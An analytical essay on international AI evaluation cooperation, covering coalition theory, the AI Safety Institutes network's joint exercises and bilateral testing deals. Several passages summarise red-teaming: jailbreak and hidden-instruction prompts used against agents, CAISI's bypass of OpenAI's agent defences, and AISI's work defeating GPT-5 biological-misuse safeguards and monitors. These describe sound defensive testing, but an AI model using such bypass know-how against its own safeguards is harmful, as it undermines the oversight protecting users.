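A group might be the right size in theory and still fall apart because each member would do better by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), starting from the fact that no third party can make a state keep its word. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member gains by leaving. It is fully stable if no outsider gains by joining either.

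A paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through a version of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each chooses how much effort to put into protecting a shared resource. One unit of effort by any country is worth 10 to every country, but a country's own costs rise with the square of its effort:

net benefit to one country = 10Q − 0.125q²

Here q is the country's own effort and Q is the total effort of all countries. A country acting alone puts in 40 units, because the burden of any further unit would exceed the 10 it gets back. Countries that sign an agreement take each other's benefits into account, so two signatories put in 80 units each, three 120 each, and ten 400 each.

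| Signatories | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The ten countries would be best off as a group if all of them signed, but that agreement wouldn't last. A country that left would cut its effort from 400 units to 40, which would save it 19,800. The other nine would then cut their effort a little, because they would no longer take that country's benefit into account. All these cuts together would reduce its benefits by only 7,200, so it would end up with 32,600 instead of 20,000.

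The other countries can't credibly threaten anything worse, since cutting their effort further would hurt them too. Members gain by leaving until only three remain. At that size, a member's net benefit is 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, and an outsider's would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined. The three-country agreement achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

Barrett's central assumption is that nobody can enforce the agreement. This fits AI testing well, because institutes cooperate voluntarily and no court could order one to keep running tests for its partners.

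The numbers also depend on outsiders benefiting from the members' work as much as members do, which is only partly true of testing. Outsiders benefit equally from repaired safeguards and published reports, but a coalition can stop sending confidential results to a state that leaves. In the FAO's example, a country gains 12,600 by leaving the agreement of ten. If the remaining nine could withhold about 39% of the benefit it gets from their work, no single country would gain by leaving. A coalition that shares some valuable secrets may therefore hold together better than one that publishes everything, although the same secrets make large groups risky in the leak example.

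The model also adds up everyone's effort, but in designing a test the best single effort counts most. So there is no reason to expect exactly three countries. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies with the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 would be a "small" number for others.

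The FAO also describes a version in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish a deserter in later rounds. Full cooperation can then survive in a case where a single round supports no agreement, but only up to a certain number of countries. Testing is repeated too, because developers keep releasing new models. An institute that breaks its word over one model can expect its partners to remember it at the next, but this deters the institute only if it expects to need them again.

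A shared fear of disaster may not hold a coalition together if its members don't know when the disaster would begin. Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries when everyone knows the exact point at which a climate catastrophe begins and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. When that point is uncertain, coordination normally collapses. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. AI testing looks more like the case where the starting point is uncertain, because nobody knows at what level of capability a disaster becomes likely. OpenAI's "Critical" level is a line that one company drew for its own decisions.

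### Starting small and adding members

A coalition can also survive by requiring very little of its members. Political scientists distinguish an agreement's breadth, the number of states in it, from its depth, how much it requires them to do beyond what they would have done anyway. Breadth and depth tend to conflict because a broad agreement has to be acceptable to reluctant members.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) pointed out in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that multilateral organisations usually grow over time, and argued that this growth can be a deliberate strategy. The states that want the organisation can admit others in sequence, according to their preferences, instead of inviting everyone to the founding conference.

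The order in which states join a coalition could affect how many tests it runs. Suppose five states want to run 9, 8, 6, 5 and 5 joint tests a year. Each prefers whatever number is closest to its own, and any state that stays out takes part in none. If all five found the coalition together and decide by majority, they will settle on 6, because three of them oppose anything higher. If the two states that want the most tests start alone and agree on 8, the state that wants 6 will still join, because it prefers 8 tests to none. The two founders can then outvote it. A fourth state will join for the same reason, and the number will stay at 8 because the group is split two against two. When the fifth state joins, those who want fewer tests have a majority and can bring the number down to 6. The founders can prevent that by stopping at four members or by requiring four votes out of five for any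 change.

Starting with a small group and adding members step by step only works if the founders control who joins and when, and if newcomers would rather accept the existing terms than stay out. AI testing met those conditions for a while. Britain and the United States were already testing unreleased models together when the Network first met, and other states would have wanted the same access. But the two countries didn't use that access to build a larger group, and they published their next evaluation after the meeting as a pair.

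A voting rule can protect a demanding agreement from reluctant newcomers, but it does little if a founder loses interest. A coalition built around Britain and the United States in 2024 would have had to cope with the later upheaval at the American institute.

### Clubs that penalise outsiders

The economist William Nordhaus doubted that climate coalitions could grow large on their own. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives four conditions for a successful club:

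- its members share something with the character of a public good;
- every member gains from belonging, even after paying its dues;
- members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves;
- nobody wants to leave.

Nordhaus found that without penalties, coalitions tend to stay small or achieve little. In a simple version of his model, ten identical countries split into five pairs. The countries in each pair cut emissions twice as much as they would alone, but that is still only a fifth of the best level. Groups of three are just as stable in this version, and Nordhaus chose pairs for simplicity. The model is therefore better evidence that stable groups are small than that two is a special number.

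Nordhaus also described how members can turn on one another when they can renegotiate who gets what. Suppose that states A, B and C gain 300 by cooperating, split it equally, and can change the split by majority vote. A and B can vote to take 110 each and leave C with 80. But C could then offer B 120 and keep 100, leaving A with 80. No division is stable, because two of the three can always find another that they both prefer. Testing partners divide early access, credit and influence over the final report rather than money. Nordhaus's remedy was to negotiate a single common figure, the price of carbon, instead of a separate target for each country. A testing coalition could similarly fix its rules for access before anyone knows which model they will apply to.

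His main proposal was to make staying out expensive. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff of perhaps 2% on everything they import from non-members. He calculated that a low tariff would attract most countries as long as the carbon price was no higher than about $50 a tonne. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out.

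Countries that punish a deserter by polluting more, as in Barrett's model, also harm themselves. Tariffs avoid this problem because they penalize the deserter through trade, and in Nordhaus's model the countries that impose them gain. In the FAO's example, any outside penalty above 12,600 would have kept all ten countries in.

AI testing doesn't meet this condition at present. Members lose little by excluding a state that contributes nothing, but exclusion only deprives that state of the club's own benefits. None of the testing partnerships among institutes comes with a tariff or similar penalty. The European Union's fines for refusing access to a model fall on companies, not on governments that stay out of a coalition. US export controls are a stronger tool, since the United States could in principle offer American models only to governments that follow its testing rules. That would give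 it great power over the other states, much like a hub's.

Tariffs might not work even if testing partners adopted them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to change behaviour may lack credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus himself wanted new trade law that would forbid retaliation against club members. A group of smaller states could hardly count on that protection if it penalised the United States. Barrett preferred to address climate change through separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The equivalent for testing would be one agreement on cyber tests, another on biological tests and perhaps a third on warnings, each with the members that suit it.

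Nordhaus also assumed that governments pursue their national economic welfare, and deliberately ignored partisan and ideological behaviour. This seriously limits how well his analysis applies to AI testing, where a political shift in one country can matter more than the costs and benefits of the tests.

### When to expect a pair

These theories, together with the arithmetic of leaks and hubs, suggest several developments that an outside observer could look for. Each makes it more likely that two parties will take over work from a coalition:

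- Two members start to build tests from classified intelligence, or to exchange results through channels that the others can't use. This suggests that a leak has become more costly.
- A member suffers a serious breach and the coalition has no way to suspend it. If the coalition can suspend it, theory predicts a group with one member fewer, not a pair.
- Two institutes produce nearly all the findings. Developers' safety documents often name the institute that found a weakness, so anyone can count them.
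- Developers allow less time for testing than the coalition needs to agree on a report.
- The coalition publishes so much that a member could cut its budget, or leave, and lose almost nothing.
- Members renegotiate early access for each new model, which gives any two of them the chance to cut out a third.
- The coalition's commitments become vaguer as it grows, while two of its members sign a more demanding agreement of their own.
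- One party controls something that everyone needs and insists on bargaining with the others separately. In that case the pair reflects that party's power, and the other states may be worse off than they were in the coalition.

A pair may take over one job and leave the rest to the coalition, and which job it takes suggests why. The risk of leaks gives states a reason to move secret work out of a large group, but not to stop working together on methods they intend to publish. Free-riding should weaken published work most, since a state can use it without having contributed. If ten institutes keep writing guidance together while two of them test the unreleased models, secrecy is a likelier explanation than free-riding. If the joint guidance stops too, secrecy is probably not the only cause.

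## What has the ten-member testing network done?

The Network published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. Its members have compared methods, translated tests and checked one another's results. No published report shows them testing an unreleased model together.

The United States launched the Network in May 2024, but its members date its founding to their first meeting that November. They say its purpose is to build internationally recognised ways of measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

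### The pilot: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, with some input from other members. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented the exercise as a pilot to explore methods rather than produce new safety findings.

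The institutes used three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions whose answers aren't in the text, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in 14 languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones, but this mattered little because they mainly wanted to compare their testing methods.

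On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Either setting can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

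A country that had accepted Singapore's first result without repeating the test would have believed that the model got 10.1% of the problems wrong, when the true figure was about 3.8%. This is a practical difficulty for mutual recognition. Singapore's institute was competent and the test was simple, but the error was discovered only because two other institutes had run the same test.

The institutes deliberately chose different methods for SQuAD2.0. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the correct answer that the model gave with the share of the model's answer that was correct.

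| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

This time the figures differed because the American team had spent longer improving its instructions, not because anyone had made a mistake. The extra work brought its figure closer to the best the model could do. A government worried about misuse would want that higher figure, because criminals can improve their instructions too. A company that wants to know how a model will perform for its ordinary staff might learn more from the British figure.

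Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in other languages. The members concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

### Ten languages

The Network followed up on that problem in its next exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the language tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The institutes then translated the prompts, with some gaps, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

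Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the languages then graded them again, and their grade counted if it differed from the model's. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

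On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English, and no language fell more than about 10 to 15 points behind it. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the best-performing other language beat English by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

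The automated grader was less reliable than its overall results suggested. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, and on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because so much practical detail seemed to encourage the test.

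Canada's institute handled Cantonese, and one of its prompts concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there. Translation alone can't fix a question whose right answer depends on local law, so the institutes would have to rewrite such questions for each country.

These results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had only a few human graders. Small differences between languages therefore mean little, but the cases where human graders disagreed with the automated grader are useful because they show what kinds of mistakes it made.

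Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. It ran 40 hacking tasks from a public benchmark, Cybench, in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, or 800 attempts in total. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on the prompts beforehand and using AISI's Inspect software sped up the review. In the pilot, the institutes had to work out afterwards why their results differed.

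### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. AISI called it the Network's largest exercise yet. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that couldn't affect anyone outside the test.

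Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file or website with a hidden malicious instruction. A third group involved an accidental risk. For example, the user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

The larger model, whose weights its developer keeps private, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, downloadable model passed between 14% and 35%. The best results for a single type of task were about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the February tests of ordinary chat. Seah and colleagues thought this might mean agents are harder to keep safe, but noted that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

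The low scores are also a weaker measure of safety than they appear. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it, and in some cases if it couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution. Some failures therefore reflected a lack of skill rather than dangerous behavior, and a less capable agent may also fail to commit a fraud that a better one would complete.

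Automated graders again made too many mistakes to replace people. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one grading model disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and another about 28%. When the task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, the graders classed it as harmless.

AISI led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They wanted to know which settings affected an agent's success. Doubling the amount of text the agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. The agents could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

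The Network seems to have published no joint exercise since. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later ones up to October 2026 and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). But two members, Singapore and South Korea, continued the work on leaks as a pair. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival.

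### Who did the work

Adan and colleagues also went through the reports on all three exercises and recorded what each member did:

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
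| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that no report mentions the work, but the member may still have done it. The pilot's report, for example, names only the pilot's three leaders.

After helping to lead the pilot, the United States had a much smaller role. It took part in the February 2025 exercise, and the Network's summary credits it with input and analysis for the cybersecurity tests. Neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) includes it among the participants in that exercise's language tests. For July 2025, Seah and colleagues, AISI and the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) all leave the United States out of their lists of participants, and Adan and colleagues count it as absent. None of them gives a reason.

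Kenya contributed more to the tests over time but gained no more control over them. In February 2025 it graded and analysed the Swahili answers. In July it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the accompanying tools. Apart from the leaders, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and graded them by its own rules.

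Adan and colleagues argue that members in this position take part in testing without gaining the ability to test independently. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. National wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work, since Canada also ran no models in any exercise on record. It's unclear from the reports whether either country chose its role.

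To show why control matters, Adan and colleagues point out that the automated graders in the agent tests were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. They note that Kenya had little control over the tests and that India, where Telugu and Hindi are widely spoken, wasn't a member. In the February exercise, however, the grader did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped to lead the exercise and ran tests of its own, and Swahili wasn't among the six languages with the most disagreement. Adan and colleagues say the records can't show whether the division of work caused the errors.

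The pilot gives a better reason to let more members run tests, since the other institutes' scores were what exposed Singapore's error.

The Network has mainly shared three of the six jobs in a safety test, which are design, running and interpretation. Much of the design work was adapting and translating existing tests. France went further by letting Britain run France's internal cybersecurity benchmark, which shows that members will sometimes share a test that isn't public.

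The Network had little need for special access to models. Anyone could download the models it named. The July 2025 report doesn't name the models tested, one of which had private weights, but it mentions no access before release, and South Korea was able to run its own tests on the private-weight model too. By contrast, the American and British institutes were already testing unreleased models together during the pilot.

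The Network's joint work did not include acting on results or warning others. In Paris, the Network told readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system was unsafe or suitable for release.

### From exercises to guidance

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* that the change reflected new priorities. The UK government confirmed it the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became the Network's coordinator, a role that includes leading the work on shared guidance.

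Britain and the United States had already dropped "Safety" from their own institutes' names that year, while Singapore, South Korea and Canada kept it. The Network's new name describes the work it had done from the start, since even its pilot, a year earlier, was more about measurement than safety.

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including which information evaluators should keep to themselves and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

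The American government described the same work in more political terms. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to support practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for American interests. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network. The British announcement of the new name was mostly about public trust.

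These aims don't have to conflict. A country can promote its own interests by persuading others to use its methods, and NIST said the consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The guidance that followed in July 2026 builds on NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests and repeatedly refers readers to it. So although the United States was absent from the last joint exercise, it hosted the San Diego meeting and had considerable influence on what the Network wrote afterwards.

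*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for independent evaluators who use existing tests and have software grade the answers. Much of its advice addresses problems that the exercises had exposed. It advises evaluators to check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, start with a small run, read the transcripts of failures, and investigate any large difference between their results and the developer's published scores. Someone who followed this advice would have had a good chance of catching the error in Singapore's GSM8K test without help from another institute.

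In its guidance, the Network also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because this can make a model look better than it is. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test.

At least one lesson from the exercises is already out of date. In July 2025, a larger text limit made almost no difference to agents' results, though AISI warned that more capable models might behave differently. The guidance refers to later AISI research in which agents solved more cyber tasks when they had a larger computing budget.

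Some members have also addressed the open questions individually. AISI reports that Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision.

### Is agreement on methods enough?

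In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the international AI summits. The exercises partly support this view. The pilot revealed Singapore's error. The language tests brought together speakers of ten languages, which few institutes could have done alone, and those speakers found mistakes that the automated grader had missed.

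Institutes also need common methods before they can divide up the work in more ambitious ways. If two institutes test the same model and get different scores, they need to know whether the model behaved differently or whether one of them set a stricter limit on its answers. Until they can tell, neither can safely rely on the other's results.

Critics could reply that the Network has avoided the work that matters most for dangerous models. Its guidance excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, the building of new tests, and even the interpretation of results. Some of the eight points of agreement also require very little, such as the point that tests should have a purpose, which hardly any evaluator would dispute.

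It would be unfair to expect all of this from a first document. New evaluators are likely to begin with automated tests, and the members plan to test agents next. Some of the missing work, such as breaking a model's safeguards, is too sensitive to share among ten members. But secrecy doesn't excuse the lack of common rules for interpreting results, because the members could publicly agree on what score would be worrying without revealing any test questions.

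The exercises are a stronger achievement than the documents, because they produced evidence that members could use to correct their own work. No more exercises have appeared since July 2025, and no member has publicly explained why. Secrecy doesn't easily explain the gap, because nearly all the models the Network tested were available to anyone. The effort of organising nine or ten institutes may have played a part, and Singapore and South Korea's later test shows that two countries could continue work on the same subject.

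## What do two-party deals cover?

Governments test unreleased models mostly through bilateral deals. In some, a developer gives a government institute early access to a model. In others, two governments agree to work together on testing. In 2025 two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also tested each other's models. These deals have led to far more testing of advanced models than the Network has, but outsiders see little of the results, and either party can usually stop at will.

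### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties plan to do. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together and share information about all their activities. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and would "explore" exchanging staff.

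The institutes could share information only as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. If a developer gives one institute a model on condition that it keeps the results to itself, a memorandum between governments doesn't remove that condition.

In late 2024, the institutes exceeded their plan by testing two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The memorandum couldn't have given them access to these models, because the governments didn't own them, but both developers had signed agreements with the American institute that August. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they planned further tests as their agreements with AI companies allowed.

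The institutes ran separate tests and discussed their methods and findings with each other. In many tests, the model worked as an agent. Testing software gave it a task and tools, then repeatedly carried out its proposed action in an isolated environment and showed it the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Before testing, staff tried the setup on practice tasks and fixed faults that might hold the model back.

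They ran the same tests on older models for comparison. The table shows Claude's main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and o1's hacking scores from the second joint report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Model | Institute | Test | Score | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 40 public hacking tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
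| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | General reasoning | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | US | 40 public hacking tasks | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | Hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
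| o1 | UK | Hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

In the o1 figures, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The machine-learning score is an average, where 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved.

The two institutes got different results when they tested o1's hacking ability. In the American test, o1 beat the best older model by ten percentage points, but in the British test it only matched the best older model on the apprentice tasks and did worse on the easier ones. The American tasks all came from public competitions, while the British institute used 15 public tasks and 32 privately developed ones. A model may have seen public tasks and their solutions during training, so the private ones are a useful check.

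Neither result is very firm. Ten points on the American test is four tasks out of 40, and the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight points for a score of 45%. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools. Both institutes adapted their software to help it, but they thought a version better suited to tools might score higher.

The institutes tested Claude's safeguards with partly different methods and got similar results. The American team used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. AISI added jailbreaks of its own and also got past the safeguards routinely.

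Even in this partnership, AISI withheld its results on Claude's biological abilities, so the public saw only the American institute's. The American institute gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical research, and Claude usually scored well below human experts. With specialist software, though, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

The o1 test also drew on people who rarely take part in public research. Experts from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and assessed how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Intelligence staff might be less willing to do this for a group of ten governments.

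Anthropic received the first findings before it released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024. The institutes published their report four weeks later. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the joint test took place and adds that METR, an independent evaluator, made its own assessment.

The partnership outlasted the change of government in Washington. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a later technology agreement between the two countries, lists talent exchange between the institutes and better measurement of AI models among its aims. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported in September 2025 that CAISI had recently completed research and evaluations with the two developers in partnership with AISI.

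### Australia, Canada and Norway

Britain signed or renewed partnerships with three other countries in 2026. None of them gives either side access to an unreleased model or includes a firm plan for a joint test.

The agreement with Australia came in May. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists the agreement's aims as sharing information about AI risks and good testing practice, doing joint research, and supporting the Network. The deal is therefore meant to help the coalition, not replace it. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so most of the early help probably went from Britain to Australia.

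Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of work:

- **Standards:** the two countries will work on compatible standards for AI security, partly so that each can recognise good practice in the other.
- **Information:** they will improve how they share it, and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.
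- **Technical work:** they will hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and testing methods. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Using Five Eyes channels is the most practical of these commitments. Governments have spent decades building secure ways to pass intelligence to these allies, and two testing institutes would struggle to build anything as good. Six of the Network's ten members don't belong to the alliance, which would make it hard for them to join the arrangement later. The pair also depends on a larger group, since an alliance of five countries set up the channels.

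Coordinated evaluations have made less progress. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and almost two and a half years later they were still only exploring such evaluations.

The agreement with Norway, which isn't a member of the Network, is weaker still. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November, ministers "committed to explore" six areas, including computing infrastructure and defence. Only one mainly concerns AI testing. Under it, AISI and its counterpart AI Norway would share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, and the two countries' cyber defence agencies would help with the cyber part. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and all the work depends on available resources.

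These deals make AISI more of a hub for knowledge, but not for access to models.

### What developers give CAISI

The American institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies in close collaboration with AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

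Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Those were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of what CAISI receives. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A cyber test could therefore draw on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work, although NIST doesn't describe any particular test.

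By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, compared with the Network's three joint exercises. Some of the evaluations were of advanced models that were still unreleased. But NIST's total seems to combine work before and after release, without a breakdown. A quick check of a released model would count the same as a long investigation of an unreleased one.

The agreements also help the American government follow "the state of international AI competition", in NIST's words. Partners might have less claim to see results that CAISI collected for that purpose. NIST named AISI as a partner when it announced the 2024 agreements but didn't mention the institute in May 2026. This may mean very little, since a press release is not a contract and the two institutes were working together just months before.

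In August 2026, the White House added a separate framework for testing whether the most advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had completed the framework, which President Trump ordered on 2 June, by the deadline and were discussing the next steps. Developers could still refuse the tests. The framework is not a bilateral deal, but if developers take part, it could lead to more uniform tests than separately negotiated agreements would.

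### How close the work can get

OpenAI says that in July 2025 it worked with CAISI, a government institute, on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software for its user. Early access to the product helped CAISI's experts understand the system, and they later attacked the released version.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. It then found a way around those defences that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

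AISI's work on biological misuse took longer. From May 2025, its testers tried to find general methods of getting past the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them:

- prototypes of its safeguards;
- versions of its models without some of the usual restrictions;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for danger.

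OpenAI also switched off some defences so that AISI could test the others separately. The two teams met about once a week. AISI reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested them again. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general method of attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

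This account comes from the developer, and the partnership makes the developer look good. AISI also had help that criminals wouldn't get, and some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder to discover from outside. Even so, the flaws and repairs are specific enough to show that testing led to changes in the products.

OpenAI built special versions of its systems for AISI and adjusted them during testing, which it could hardly have done for ten institutes at once. OpenAI concluded that continuing partnerships can be more useful than one-off pre-release tests.

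### What developers promise AISI

Britain and OpenAI expressed a "shared intent" to work together in their July 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. DBTA's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner to Accelerate AI Innovation* describes non-binding commitments to explore several kinds of work, including a wider partnership with AISI. OpenAI was already sharing its most advanced models for safety tests, according to TechRepublic's *UK Deepens Ties With OpenAI to Compete With US & China*, so it didn't need the memorandum to give AISI access.

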